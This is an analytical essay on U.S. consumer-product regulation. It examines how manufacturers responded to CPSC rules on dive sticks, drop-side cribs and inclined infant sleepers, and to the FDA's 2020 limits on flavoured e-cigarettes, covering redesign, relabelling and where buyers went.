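Dive sticks are toys that children fetch from the bottom of a swimming pool. In the 1990s most were rigid plastic batons about eight inches long, weighted to stand upright on the pool floor. A child who jumped or sat down in shallow water could land on one. By November 2000 CPSC had confirmed nine impalement injuries to children aged three to nine, six of which needed surgery, according to its *Dive Sticks* (2001).

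In June 1999 the agency announced voluntary recalls by 15 manufacturers and importers, which cleared most of the dive sticks from the market. It then wrote a rule because the hazard came from the type of product, not any one brand, and because new firms could easily start making such a cheap, simple toy. The rule bans dive sticks that are rigid, sink to the bottom and stand upright. It exempts sticks that come to rest more than 45 degrees from vertical.

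A stick that bends easily enough is also allowed. A tester clamps the stick upright and slowly presses a metal disc down on the top for up to 40 seconds. If the force reaches five pounds, the stick fails. The agency chose five pounds because it is about a third of the weight of a small child just learning to walk. In the staff's tests, the force on rigid sticks passed 25 pounds in under three seconds, while flexible ones bent and never reached five.

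Makers could comply by using softer plastic in the same moulds or by moving the centre of gravity so that the stick would lie down. The CPSC estimated that this would cost at most two to four cents a stick, for a toy that sold for about a dollar. Some manufacturers were already developing flexible sticks when it issued the final rule in March 2001. Either the recalls or the coming rule could have prompted them. The CPSC had said in July 1999 that it meant to regulate, published the test a year later, and then adopted it unchanged, so a firm that designed to the draft did not waste its money.

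Dive sticks nearly fit the predictions of technology forcing. They are also consistent with the view that the conditions for a product's return matter most, since firms had an exact test to meet. But the case lacks an injury count from the years after the rule. The CPSC based its confidence in soft sticks on the lab test and on the absence of any impalement by a flexible object in its own files or the medical literature. The new toys can still cause injuries. In one case, someone threw a foam stick with a weighted plastic end and it cut another person's scalp.

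An earlier fix failed because it relied on the owner to attach a part. A three-year-old boy suffered a serious internal injury from a stick that came with an attachment to stop it standing upright, but nobody had put the attachment on.

### How a drop-side crib fails

A drop-side crib has one long side that slides up and down on metal or plastic hardware. CPSC (2010) explained in a May warning that this hardware is the weak point. It breaks or bends in ordinary use, wood shrinks, screws work loose, and parts can get lost whenever the crib is moved or reused for another baby. One corner of the side can eventually detach from the frame. If a bottom corner detaches, a baby can roll into the gap and suffocate between the mattress and the rail. If a top corner detaches, the side and the frame form a V in which a baby can strangle.

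Parents often could not see the danger. Some had installed the drop side incorrectly, in several cases because the instructions were confusing, and it still slid up and down normally while straining the hardware. In other cases, someone noticed that the side had come off and repaired it at home, but the repair failed.

The CPSC tied 32 deaths since 2000, and possibly 14 more, to detached drop sides. It recalled more than 11 million cribs of all kinds between 2007 and the end of 2010, more than four years' worth of new sales. All but seven of the 46 recalls were for defects, not violations of the federal crib rules, according to CPSC's *Safety Standards for Full-Size Baby Cribs and Non-Full-Size Baby Cribs* (2010). Those rules were then nearly 30 years old.

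### The 2010 standard and what replaced the drop side

Congress had already told the CPSC to write a mandatory crib standard, so the agency did not need to ban anything. ASTM's 2009 revision of its voluntary standard effectively ended the traditional drop side, and many makers stopped selling drop-side cribs before any federal rule required it. CPSC's *Proposed standard to address drop side and mattress support hazards* (2010) describes how the agency then worked with ASTM, consumer groups and manufacturers on a stronger version. Commissioners approved the final rule unanimously in December 2010, and it took effect on 28 June 2011.

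No part of a crib's side may now move if it is less than 20 inches above the mattress support. Since a full-size crib's sides must rise at least 26 inches above the support at its lowest setting, this leaves at least the top six inches free to fold. The tests are meant to imitate years of use:

- A machine shakes each side with 27 pounds of force, 9,000 times vertically and 9,000 times horizontally.
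- A 45-pound weight drops over and over onto the mattress.
- Slats must withstand 80 pounds.
- Key parts must either fit together only one way or carry markings that show when someone has put them on wrongly.

The CPSC also made the industry's crib test stricter. ASTM let testers retighten the screws halfway through, and at least one commenter wanted to keep that. The CPSC refused, because loose screws had contributed to at least ten deaths and parents do not keep retightening a crib's screws while a child is using it. In one crib test that CPSC staff took part in, a wing nut loosened by several turns and the crib failed.

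None of the replacements was a new invention. Most cribs now have four fixed sides. For parents who find it hard to reach over a rail, some have a gate at the top that folds down on a long hinge, a design that was already common in 2010. In Ashford and colleagues' terms, this was diffusion rather than innovation. The agency had received no reports of accidents with hinged sides, though this is weaker evidence of safety if few such cribs were in use. Fixed sides may even help a little with falls, because a crib that needs no space underneath for a sliding side can sit lower. In a sample the staff measured, drop-side cribs stood 33 to 43 inches high and the others 32 to 39.75 inches.

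Recalls had produced a cheaper fix, a device that locks the drop side in place. The agency would not accept it under the new standard because an owner could remove it.

### Who paid

Much of the cost fell on child-care centres and hotels, because the standard also covered cribs they were already using. The CPSC estimated that centres would need to replace about 774,000 cribs at around $500 each, or $387 million, and one commenter put the total at $600 million. Centres normally bought about 77,000 cribs a year, a tenth of the number they would now need. They had until December 2012 to comply, and some feared going out of business. The agency acknowledged that higher fees could push families into informal care that might be less safe, and that some centres would switch to mesh-sided play yards at $100 to $200 each.

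The burden on makers was uneven. Of 36 small American manufacturers of full-size cribs, 24 already met the industry standard or said they did, and the CPSC expected the rule to cause them little trouble. The other 12 might have had to redesign their cribs substantially, and two of those depended almost entirely on full-size cribs and matching furniture or bedding. One child-care centre worried that the rule would eliminate a careful company with an excellent record. In reply, the CPSC predicted that makers would probably replace failing models with modified ones and that few firms would close. Most of these firms also sold other products.

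Second-hand shops cannot tell by looking whether an old crib meets the safety standard. In its current guidance for businesses, the CPSC tells these shops to destroy any full-size crib made before 28 June 2011 unless the seller has written proof that it complies.

### Did fewer babies die?

Better crib design could not have prevented most deaths in cribs. Of 147 deaths reported to an agency monitoring project between November 2007 and April 2010, 107 had nothing to do with the crib's structure, and extra bedding was the main cause. Structural failure accounted for 35 deaths, including 18 from drop sides. Falls were the most common type of incident overall, and the new standard addresses them only with warning labels. Total crib deaths are therefore a poor measure of how well the standard works.

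The share of deaths caused by defects is a better guide. By the Pacific Legal Foundation's count, it fell from 38% to 9% in about fifteen years. A rise in other deaths alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Deaths from defects would have fallen by about 84% if deaths from other causes stayed level, and by about two thirds even if those doubled.

It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the 2010 standard. In the monitoring project, structural failures accounted for 24% of deaths. The project and the foundation counted deaths differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the improvement had begun before June 2011. Recalls, the 2009 voluntary standard and the makers who dropped the design early could all have contributed. So could the retirement of old cribs, since the agency found that the danger grows with age. After 2011 the standard would have worked slowly,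 because parents could keep the cribs they owned and some cribs last 15 years or longer.

Recall numbers don't help separate these causes. The wave of recalls in 2007–2010 reflected the agency's search for unsafe cribs, and fewer recalls afterwards could mean that cribs were safer, that the unsafe ones had already been recalled, or that there were fewer inspectors.

### Why bans collect the hardest products

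The CPSC must try standards before it turns to a ban, so the products it bans tend to be those that engineers can't fix, such as lawn darts.

An invented example shows how large the resulting selection effect can be. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 dangerous products, of which 70 can be made safe and 30 cannot. The regulator classifies 90% of each group correctly, setting standards for the products it thinks are fixable and banning the rest. Firms redesign 60% of the fixable products and none of the others, regardless of which rule they face. The regulator therefore bans 34 products, and firms redesign about 4 of them, or 12%. It sets standards for the other 66, and firms redesign about 38, or 57%. A researcher who compared 12% with 57% would conclude that bans discourage redesign, although the choice of rule made no difference.

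A fair comparison of bans and standards needs products that were equally easy to fix, and dive sticks and cribs come close. The CPSC banned dive sticks and set a standard for cribs, and makers had safer versions of both on the way before the federal rules took effect. The CPSC could ban dive sticks even though they were fixable because it used a different law, the Federal Hazardous Substances Act, which did not require it to find that no standard would work.

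| Product | Source of the danger | Did the product need it? | CPSC's rule | What makers sold next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn darts | Narrow, weighted metal tip | Yes, to stick in the grass | Ban (1988) | Blunt darts that bounce |
| Dive sticks | Rigid stick standing upright | No | Ban with exemptions (2001) | Flexible sticks |
| Drop-side cribs | Sliding side that wears out | No, a hinged gate also gives easy access | Standard (2010) | Fixed sides, some with folding tops |
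| Glowing embers for gas fires | Asbestos | Only for looks | Ban | Embers made without asbestos |

The last product in the table is an exception. The CPSC banned artificial embers containing asbestos under its main statute, and makers were already using four substitutes, including mica and rock wool, though no maker claimed they looked as good. The agency expected every producer to have stopped using asbestos by the time the ban began. No standard could make asbestos embers safe, but the ban covered only the ingredient, not the fireplace. The selection effect is therefore strongest where a ban covers a whole product, and weakest where it covers one part that makers can replace. Makers of lawn darts could not replace the dangerous part because the game depended on it.

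When Congress itself bans a product, as it did with inclined sleepers and crib bumpers, it does not have to find that a safety standard is infeasible, so products banned this way may have been easier to fix.

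## Whether the hazard or only the label changes: inclined infant sleepers

Whether anyone could make an inclined sleeper safe depends on what buyers wanted. Parents who wanted only a bed for a newborn could already buy a bassinet, a small bed on a stand with a nearly flat mattress. Parents who wanted the slope could not have it safely, because the slope was part of the danger. Unlike crib makers, makers of inclined sleepers could also try to sell their product as a chair, because a padded frame that holds a baby at an angle looks much like one.

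### The slope was the selling point

Linda Chapman, an industrial designer at Fisher-Price, had a baby son who slept badly, and around 1999 or 2000 his paediatrician suggested raising his head. Some doctors then believed that sleeping on a slope prevented acid reflux, which researchers later disproved. In 2008 Chapman still knew of no product that let babies sleep on a slope, so she proposed one, according to *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), the House Oversight Committee's staff report on its investigation of Fisher-Price.

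Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play Sleeper in October 2009. It held a baby on its back at 30 degrees, although paediatricians recommended a firm, flat surface. The company had consulted one doctor, who was not a paediatrician, and tried the product on 62 infants. The law did not require the company to show the CPSC any evidence that babies could safely sleep at that angle. Over ten years it sold 4.7 million units and took in at least $200 million.

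Fisher-Price studied how sales would change if it called the same product a "Soother" instead of a "Sleeper", and found that new mothers were more interested in the Sleeper. Fisher-Price kept the name in the United States even after Canada barred it in 2011 from marketing the product for sleep. Relabelling could therefore reduce sales, since some buyers wanted a place where the baby could spend the night.

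### What happened when babies lay in one

The CPSC hired Erin Mannen, a mechanical engineer at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, to find out whether the design itself was dangerous. *Biomechanical Analysis of Inclined Sleep Products* (Mannen, Carroll and colleagues, 2019) begins with the agency's files on 91 incidents. In 25 of them, caregivers had put the baby down on its back and found it on its front or side, and 21 of those babies died. In another 38, the baby was found still on its back, and 33 died.

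The team then tested ten healthy infants aged two to five months in seven sleepers, with the brand names covered, and on a crib mattress tilted to 0, 10 and 20 degrees. It had also planned to test 30 degrees, the angle of the Rock 'n Play, but dropped it after a baby slid down the mattress in a pilot test. Each test lasted up to 60 seconds. Cameras tracked the babies' movements while sensors recorded their muscle activity and blood oxygen.

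No baby had oxygen problems while lying on its back. On their fronts, the babies had to work their abdominal muscles much harder in several of the sleepers than on a flat mattress, nearly 250% harder in some. A baby who rolls over in a sleeper therefore has to hold its head clear with muscles that may soon tire. Soft padding makes this harder, because it gives way when the baby pushes against it and can mould around the face.

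Blood oxygen fell below 95% in 15 of the 70 sleeper trials in which babies lay on their fronts, compared with 3 of 30 on the mattress. The rate was about twice as high in the sleepers, but with so few trials, chance could explain the difference, which makes the muscle results firmer evidence. The three drops on the mattress occurred one at each of the three angles, so there is no sign that slope alone lowers oxygen.

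Mannen and colleagues also suspected that sleepers make rolling easier, because they bend a baby's hips and trunk into the tuck that starts a roll. This is less certain, since the only three full rolls they could measure happened on the flat mattress. The ages of the babies who died are stronger evidence. Those who rolled over in a sleeper were 4.2 months old on average, whereas babies typically learn to roll both ways at just under six months, and many parents had never seen their child roll. Makers told parents to stop using the sleeper once the baby could roll, but a baby could die the first time it rolled.

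The tests explain less about the babies who died on their backs. The team thought many had suffocated against the padded sides, but did not test how easily air passes through the materials. Ten of the 33 had colds, fevers or other breathing symptoms.

The report concluded that none of the sleepers it tested was safe for sleep. It found 10 degrees probably safe and 20 degrees unsafe, and called for more research on the angles between. It also recommended a flat surface firm enough that a weight equal to a newborn's head would sink no more than an inch. The slope was only part of the hazard, so a rule that limited only the angle would leave soft, curved products on sale.

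### How an exemption became a ban

The CPSC nearly kept the Rock 'n Play off the market in 2010, when it proposed limiting the incline of infant sleep products to five degrees. Fisher-Price wrote to ask the agency to accommodate its design, and the agency decided to exclude inclined sleepers, according to the House Oversight Committee. ASTM, the private standards body, began work on a separate voluntary standard in about 2011. A Fisher-Price engineer led the committee, which in 2015 set the limit at 30 degrees, the angle of the Rock 'n Play. ASTM kept no written reason for the figure, but CPSC officials recalled that the committee had started from the 45-degree limit for car seats and subtracted a safety margin.

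In 2017 the CPSC proposed to make this standard mandatory with one small change to a definition. It knew of 14 deaths and thought the standard dealt with the main hazards, according to its *Safety Standard for Infant Sleep Products* (2021). A later CPSC warning put the number of deaths at 73 by June 2019. If the agency had finished the 2017 rule quickly, the Rock 'n Play would have met a federal safety standard.

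A mistake by the agency brought about the recall. The law restricted what the CPSC could publish about a named company's product without going through a slow process, but in early 2019 staff accidentally gave death figures to Consumer Reports. Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million Rock 'n Plays within days of learning that the organisation would publish them. Another maker, Kids II, recalled nearly 700,000 sleepers. Similar products stayed on sale, and the Juvenile Products Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade group, said it would go on certifying them, according to Consumer Reports' *What Is the Future of the Inclined Sleeper?*

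In June 2021 the CPSC adopted a performance standard for products marketed or intended for infants up to five months old to sleep in, if no other federal sleep standard covered them. The sleep surface may slope no more than 10 degrees, and the product must also meet the bassinet standard, which requires a stand. The new standard applies to products made from 23 June 2022.

In May 2022 Congress passed the Safe Sleep for Babies Act, which bans inclined sleepers and padded crib bumpers. The House Oversight Committee (2022) linked these products to hundreds of infant deaths. From 12 November 2022, nobody could sell a sleeper for children up to a year old if it sloped more than 10 degrees, regardless of when the sleeper was made. Firms that wanted to redesign already had a clear target, because the CPSC had proposed the 10-degree limit and the bassinet tests in 2019.

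### What the CPSC expected, and what makers did

When the CPSC estimated how its 2021 rule would affect small firms, it expected them to redesign their products, stop selling them, or sell them for some other use. A major redesign could cost up to $500,000, and outside testing about $1,500 a model. Relabelling a sloped seat as a chair needed little more than new packaging and advertising. The agency thought relabelling might not reduce demand for some products, given how many rockers, bouncers and lounger chairs parents were already buying.

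By then many makers had already responded to the 2019 recalls and the proposed rule, so the analysis in CPSC's rule is partly a forecast and partly a description of changes already made.

| Product | What the CPSC expected | What makers had done by 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-framed sleepers like the Rock 'n Play | Redesign, relabelling or exit | Large firms had mostly stopped selling them or sold them as chairs and loungers; some small importers still sold them for sleep |
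| Foam sleepers | Redesign, relabelling or exit | Some firms sold the same design as loungers or floor chairs |
| Sloped inserts for play yards | Redesign, relabelling or exit | Most firms had switched to flat inserts |
| Baby hammocks | Relabelling or exit, since a hammock cannot stay flat | Some small firms had left; many home businesses remained |
| Soft baby nests and in-bed sleepers | Exit, or sale for older children or pets | Some firms sold them as loungers or for time on the baby's tummy |

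Makers flattened products where the slope was a minor feature, such as play yards (portable playpens), which parents buy with or without a sloped insert. The bassinet standard already covered these inserts when makers sold them for sleep, so firms also knew what they had to build. Where the product depended on the slope, firms mostly either kept it and renamed the product or left the market.

Parents could still buy a small, cheap bed. Bassinets that met the federal standard cost $50 to $75, while hard-framed inclined sleepers cost $40 to $120. Firms had also recently introduced bassinets that rock and small folding play yards. These are the closest thing to a safer replacement for the Rock 'n Play, though they came out before the rule took effect and not necessarily from the firms that could no longer sell their sleepers.

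Some buyers probably moved to products that were no safer. The CPSC thought part of the demand had shifted to flat products that no standard yet covered, such as compact bassinets without stands. It knew of 11 deaths in flat, unregulated sleep products in 2019 and 2020, including several in soft in-bed sleepers. This is partly why the agency broadened the 2021 rule beyond inclined products.

### The soothers that stayed on sale

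Fisher-Price kept selling the sloped 4-in-1 Rock 'n Glide Soother after it recalled the Rock 'n Play. Four infants died in the soother between April 2019 and February 2020, according to U.S. PIRG's *Fisher-Price announces recalls after four babies died in 10 months*. Caregivers had reportedly laid them on their backs without straps and later found them on their stomachs. In June 2021, the company recalled the soother and a similar glider, about 175,000 units in all. Owners could get a refund, according to CPSC's *Fisher-Price Recalls 4-in-1 Rock ‘n Glide Soothers After Four Infant Deaths* (2021).

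Fisher-Price must already have been selling the soother when it recalled the Rock 'n Play, because a baby died in the soother that same month. This suggests that the company did not need to relabel the recalled product, as it may appear to have done, because it already sold a similar one. A recall covers particular models, so a firm can comply in full and still sell the same hazard under a different model name.

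Days after the soother recall, a congresswoman pointed out at a House hearing that Fisher-Price still sold a bouncer and a swing with "Dreams" in their names. *Waking up to the dangers of inclined infant sleepers*, an article for the consumer group U.S. PIRG, describes the exchange. In it, Teresa Murray asked what would happen if makers renamed their sleepers "rockers" or "loungers", or marketed them for babies older than five months. The 2021 rule left both options open. In its small-business analysis, the CPSC presented relabelling as a way for firms to reduce their costs, not as evasion.

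### Closing the gaps in the label

Congress closed part of this gap with the 2022 Act. The 2021 rule covered products "marketed or intended" for infant sleep, and the Act added products "designed" for it. The Act also raised the age limit from five months to one year, so a firm could no longer avoid regulation by advertising the same sleeper for slightly older babies.

CPSC's *Ban of Inclined Sleepers for Infants* (2023) explains how the agency decides whether a product was designed for sleep. The CPSC will treat it as persuasive evidence if the firm used to market the product for sleep, or if the product is materially the same as a banned sleeper. Other signs include pillow-like padding, soothing sounds or vibrations, night-time themes, and a label that warns only against overnight or unattended sleep. Giving a sleeper an additional use does not exempt it.

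The ban does not cover rockers, swings and bouncers for babies who are awake. According to CPSC's *Inclined Sleeper FAQs*, the ban has no testing programme, so no laboratory has to check a sloped seat against it before sale. Staff have to spot a suspect product and judge its design. In 2023 a television station in Rochester, New York, found more than a dozen rockers, swings and gliders for sale that appeared to slope more than 10 degrees, all of which it described as legal, as well as a used sleeper on a resale site (WHEC's *Infant incline sleepers are now illegal, but we found them for sale*). Some of the rockers may always have been sold as rockers, so the search cannot show how much relabelling occurred.

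Many parents let babies sleep in such seats regardless of the label. In a 2014 survey cited in the 2021 rule, babies slept in the bouncer at least once a week in 70% of homes that had one, and in the swing in 91% of homes that had one. A new label may still help a little. Fisher-Price's research suggests that fewer parents would buy a "soother" as a bed for the night, and a nap with an adult in the room is less dangerous than eight hours unwatched. *Commercial infant products influence body position and muscle use*, a later study from Mannen's group, compared 13 infants in a carrier, bouncer, rocker and swing with infants on a firm flat surface. It warned that such products can bend a baby's head and trunk in ways that may hinder breathing.

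The 2021 rule left another gap. It covered loungers, which are soft cushions with a hollow for the baby, only if the maker marketed them for sleep. In late 2024 the CPSC adopted separate standards for nursing pillows and for infant support cushions, a category that includes loungers. The cushion standard applies whether or not the seller mentions sleep, and requires a firm surface with a slope of no more than 10 degrees, close to what Mannen's team had recommended for sleepers. Firms can no longer avoid regulation by removing pictures of sleeping babies from the packaging, so redesign becomes more attractive than relabelling.

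Whether firms will redesign depends partly on enforcement. Both standards took effect in spring 2025, just before the president fired three of the agency's commissioners. Heroes Technology also asked a court to suspend the cushion standard.

Crib bumpers had a simpler alternative in unpadded mesh liners, which were on sale long before the ban. Makers sold bumpers to keep babies' limbs from slipping between the slats, and mesh liners serve much the same purpose without a cushion for a baby to press its face into. Congress banned only padded bumpers, so mesh liners remain legal. But a crib with nothing on its sides is just as good for safe sleep, and safety groups summarise their advice as "bare is best".

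### "In line with instructions"

Fisher-Price argued that the Rock 'n Play was safe if parents followed the instructions, which told them to strap the baby in and to stop using the sleeper once the baby could roll. At the House hearing in June 2021, its general manager, Chuck Scothon, testified that two doctors had confirmed this and that the sleeper met the bassinet standards in force when it was introduced (House Oversight Committee's *Sleeping Danger* (2021)). The incident files partly support the company's argument. Of the 21 babies who died after turning over, caregivers had reportedly left nine unbuckled and buckled in only one. The files have no information on whether the other eleven were buckled in.

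The death count is also hard to interpret by itself. Fisher-Price told Congress of 97 reported deaths, or about one for every 48,000 Rock 'n Plays sold. About one American baby in 1,100 dies suddenly and unexpectedly in its first year, so some would have died in a popular sleeper even if it had added no risk. This comparison makes the product look safer than it was, because the 97 includes only reported deaths and each baby spent only part of its time in the sleeper. Still, the possibility of such coincidental deaths is why the case against the sleepers needed Mannen's tests as well as the death reports.

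Unused straps do not explain every case, however, because caregivers had buckled in at least six of the babies they found on their backs. An instruction to stop using the sleeper once the baby can roll does not help a parent who learns of the first roll by finding the child face down. A sleeper that is safe only if exhausted parents use it perfectly at night is poorly designed.

The best argument for keeping the product is that some babies will not settle on a flat mattress, and a tired parent with no alternative may fall asleep with the baby on a sofa or in an adult bed. Several people warned the CPSC that its rule would push families towards car seats or pillows. The agency replied that it knew of no data showing this, and that parents already used such places. This reply is weak because nobody had measured the effect. In one survey, 38% of parents slept with a baby under one at least once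 a week, so even a small shift could matter.

The American Academy of Pediatrics told the CPSC that a slope does not reduce reflux, and that a baby may slide into a position that restricts its breathing. In 2019 Ben Hoffman, who chaired one of the academy's injury-prevention committees, called for an end to the whole category. Another doctor, Hauck, wanted sloped products off the market even if makers sold them for babies who were awake, because babies fall asleep in them anyway. Iron Mountains, a children's product design firm, replied that parents need somewhere to strap in a wakeful baby while they cook or wash, and that the alternative is often the sofa. The doctors' case is stronger on reflux and overnight sleep, but Iron Mountains has a fair point about daytime use when an adult is watching.

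### Have fewer babies died?

National figures do not yet show whether the hazard has changed or only the label. The paediatricians' academy told the CPSC that deaths from sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, the unexplained death of a baby, usually during sleep) had not declined since 2000, despite years of campaigns. Commenters also cited an estimate of about 3,500 sudden unexpected infant deaths a year, a broader category that includes suffocation. These comments responded to a July 2022 proposal, so their figures predate the ban.

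Newer totals would not settle the matter either. Even if all 97 reported Rock 'n Play deaths were due to the sleeper, that is about ten a year, or 0.3% of a yearly total of 3,500. Random variation alone would move that total up or down by about 60, so a ban that prevented all of them would not be visible in it. The effect of the 2022 ban is also hard to separate because the 2019 recalls had already removed the best-selling models from shops and old sleepers remain in homes.

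Counting only deaths in inclined sleepers would miss babies who died in rockers, in the family bed or in the same seat under a new name. A useful count would cover every place where babies sleep, including sofas, compare the deaths in each place with the number of families using it, and track the same places from before the recall.

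## Where the buyers go: the 2020 limits on flavoured e-cigarettes

People who vape often depend on nicotine for years, whereas babies outgrow a sleeper within months. When a regulator removes the e-cigarette they use, vapers have a strong reason to find something else, and convenience stores sell the most harmful alternative, cigarettes. The 2020 American limits on flavoured e-cigarettes are therefore a good test of what buyers do after a product is withdrawn. Researchers have also tracked these buyers far more closely than buyers of lawn darts or sleepers.

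### What the FDA decided in 2020

The FDA gained authority over e-cigarettes in 2016. From then on, nearly every e-cigarette on sale needed its authorization, and none had it. The agency let existing products stay on the market while their makers prepared applications. An early draft of the 2016 rule would have removed flavoured products until the FDA authorized them, but senior officials deleted that provision, according to an investigation by a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

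Vaping among high-school students then rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 27.5% in 2019, though a switch from paper to electronic questionnaires may explain part of the increase. In September 2019 the government proposed banning all flavoured e-cigarettes, but never did so. FDA's *Enforcement Priorities for Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems (ENDS) and Other Deemed Products* (2020) set out a narrower policy instead, which applied from 6 February 2020. The agency said it would act first against flavoured cartridge products, except those that tasted of tobacco or menthol. A cartridge, or pod, is a small container of nicotine liquid that fits into a reusable device. A footnote excluded "completely self-contained, disposable products" from the definition.

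The FDA limited the policy to cartridge devices because teenagers overwhelmingly preferred them and one cartridge brand held about 70% of the market. The limit would also spare small vape shops, which mostly sold other kinds of device. The agency made an exception for menthol partly because, in one 2019 survey, 47.1% of twelfth-grade Juul users usually chose mint and only 5.9% chose menthol. It also wanted to leave an option for adults who smoked menthol cigarettes and might switch. Some commenters warned that teenagers would move to whichever flavours stayed on sale. The FDA acknowledged the warning but still left menthol off its priority list.

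The policy, often called a flavour ban, only set the order in which the FDA would pursue products that were already illegal, so the footnote did not make disposables legal. The agency also gave priority to any e-cigarette that was marketed to minors or whose maker did too little to keep it away from them. Its leniency covered only products on sale by 8 August 2016. Puff Bar, the disposable brand that gained most from the footnote, reached the United States in 2019, so it was illegal from the start and the FDA could have acted against it at any time.

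### How sellers responded

Juul, the main product that teenagers used, had lost its popular flavours by November 2019, three months before the FDA's policy began. The company had already stopped selling every flavour but tobacco, menthol and mint, according to LegitScript's *How Are Flavored Vapes Flourishing When the FDA Banned Them?*, a post by a company that checks online merchants. Juul Labs dropped mint that November. Mango and mint had together brought in 70% of its sales.

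Puff Bar sold the fruit flavours that Juul had given up, in a simple device, and adopted Juul's 5% nicotine strength. It halted American sales in July 2020, supposedly because it could not keep the product away from minors. In January 2021 two men who had handled its online sales and email marketing bought the brand for $17.5 million without looking at its accounts, and they relaunched it the next month. One of them told the Senate subcommittee that Puff Bar was "trying to be like JUUL". By 2021 it was the most popular e-cigarette brand among young people.

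The relaunched Puff Bar used synthetic nicotine, which is made in a laboratory. The law at that time defined a tobacco product as one "made or derived from tobacco", so Puff Bar and several other sellers argued that the FDA had no authority over them. Only the origin of the nicotine had changed, which makes this close to relabelling. In March 2022 Congress extended the FDA's authority to nicotine from any source, and the change took effect the next month, when Puff Bar had been back on sale for more than a year.

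Sellers also found smaller gaps in the policy. Some sold flavoured attachments that clip onto an ordinary pod. *Flavoured pod attachments score big as FDA fails to enforce premarket review* described this practice within months of the policy. Others gave fruit flavours vague names, such as "OMG" for orange, mango and guava, according to a Stanford Medicine article by Digitale (2021).

Elf Bar, a Chinese disposable also sold as EB Design, overtook Puff Bar and was the leading brand among American students by 2023. In May of that year the FDA told border officials to stop its shipments, but similar brands kept arriving. The Senate subcommittee found that the number of different disposables on sale rose from 365 in early 2020 to more than 5,800. Disposables' share of American e-cigarette sales grew from under 2% to a third in three years, according to Reuters figures cited by LegitScript.

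Sellers designed many new products in these years, but the designs got around the rules without reducing the harm. Fruit flavours and strong nicotine stayed, and later disposables held enough liquid for thousands of puffs. In the simple model given earlier, a firm evades the rules when it is unlikely to win approval and unlikely to be caught, and flavoured vape sellers were in that position. The FDA authorized no flavour other than tobacco until June 2024, when it authorized four menthol products, and it did not authorize flavoured devices that lock to an adult user until 2026. It also missed a September 2021 court deadline for reviewing applications by more than two years. A firm that obeyed the law would have had nothing flavoured to sell while its competitors sold many flavoured products.

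### Where the buyers went

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects sales figures from tobacco companies, found that menthol made up 63.5% of all cartridges sold in 2020. According to public sources, 77.6% of the disposables sold in December 2020 came in flavours such as fruit and candy. Reported e-cigarette sales fell from $2.70 billion in 2019 to $2.24 billion in 2020, but actual sales may not have fallen, because only two of the five companies that supplied data still sold disposables. The FTC suggested that young people had switched to substitutes rather than vaping less, but sales figures cannot establish this because they do not include buyers' ages.

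Surveys record ages, and several found the same shift. *Flavor and Device Choices Among People Who Use ENDS* (2024) compared the 2018–19 and 2021 waves of the Population Assessment of Tobacco and Health (PATH), a large national survey of the same people over several years. Every age group moved from cartridges to disposables. Vapers aged 21 and over also moved towards menthol and mint, so they partly accepted the flavours that the FDA had left alone. The flavours that younger people used hardly changed.

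The Stanford team surveyed 4,351 people aged 13 to 24 online in May 2020, three months after the policy began. About half had vaped at some time. Of these, 78% had tried a pod device and 60% a disposable, but in the past month 54% had used a disposable and 45% a pod device. The timing suggests that users moved quickly to disposables, though the team had no earlier survey of its own for comparison, and the pandemic had just closed schools.

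The best evidence on the policy's effect on young people comes from *Youth Use of e-Cigarette Flavor and Device Combinations and Brands* (Kasza, Hammond and colleagues, 2023), which compared young people who had used the sweet-flavoured cartridges that the FDA targeted with those who had used other e-cigarettes. If the policy had made it hard to keep vaping, the first group should have quit more often, but both groups kept vaping at similar rates. More than 75% of the young people who started or continued vaping in 2021 used products outside the FDA's enforcement priorities.

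Some adults went back to a more harmful product. *Impact of the FDA flavour enforcement policy on flavoured electronic cigarette use* (2022) reports a July 2021 survey of 3,533 adults who had used flavoured e-cigarettes, conducted through Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks.

| What flavoured-vape users did after the policy | Share |
|---|---|
| Switched to other flavoured devices, such as disposables or refillable tanks | 29.2% |
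| Switched to menthol pods | 18.1% |
| Switched to cigarettes or other burned tobacco | 14.1% |
| Switched to tobacco-flavoured pods | 12.0% |
| Quit vaping | 4.9% |

Nearly three times as many people switched to burned tobacco as quit vaping. The figures rely on volunteers' own accounts of why they changed, given up to seventeen months after the event, and some may have smoked all along. But even if only half as many had switched to burned tobacco, they would still outnumber those who quit.

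Shop sales in Colorado, which had no statewide flavour ban, suggest that the federal policy changed little there. *Monitoring Sales*, a data brief from the CDC Foundation, a charity that supports the US public health agency, reports that combined monthly sales of all flavours except tobacco fell by 2.3% between February 2020 and June 2024. Menthol sales rose by 37%, which offset most of the fall in mint and fruit sales. The figures exclude vape shops and online sellers.

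### Fewer teenagers vape anyway

Youth vaping has nevertheless fallen a great deal. About 20% of middle- and high-school students vaped in 2019, 6% in 2024 (Science News, *Drop in vaping drives tobacco product use by U.S. youth to a record low*) and 5.2% in 2025, when only 1.4% smoked cigarettes (FDA, *National Youth Tobacco Survey*). So teenagers as a whole did not respond by taking up smoking in large numbers. Park-Lee, Dutra and colleagues (2026, *Tobacco product use among middle and high school students*) analysed the 2025 answers of 23,630 students and found that vaping had fallen by about 18% a year since 2022. Of those who still vaped, 66.3% used disposables and 41.2% vaped on at least 20 days a month. Use of nicotine pouches, which people hold under the lip, grew among high-school students, but only 1.7% of all students used them.

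The 2020 policy probably contributed little to the decline in youth vaping, given how many young people were using products it did not target. At about the same time, a lung-injury outbreak linked to vaping had put about 2,500 people in hospital and killed 54 by mid-December 2019, though most patients had vaped cannabis products. Congress also raised the legal age for buying tobacco to 21 that month. *EVALI, anti-vaping advertising, quit attempts, and susceptibility*, a study of Californian data, points to the outbreak and anti-vaping advertising as reasons why 2019 was the turning point. In England, by contrast, youth vaping kept rising after a brief dip in 2021.

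### Did flavour bans raise smoking?

The federal policy applied everywhere at once, so there are no unaffected states to compare. State and city bans are more useful because researchers can compare places that adopted them with places that did not.

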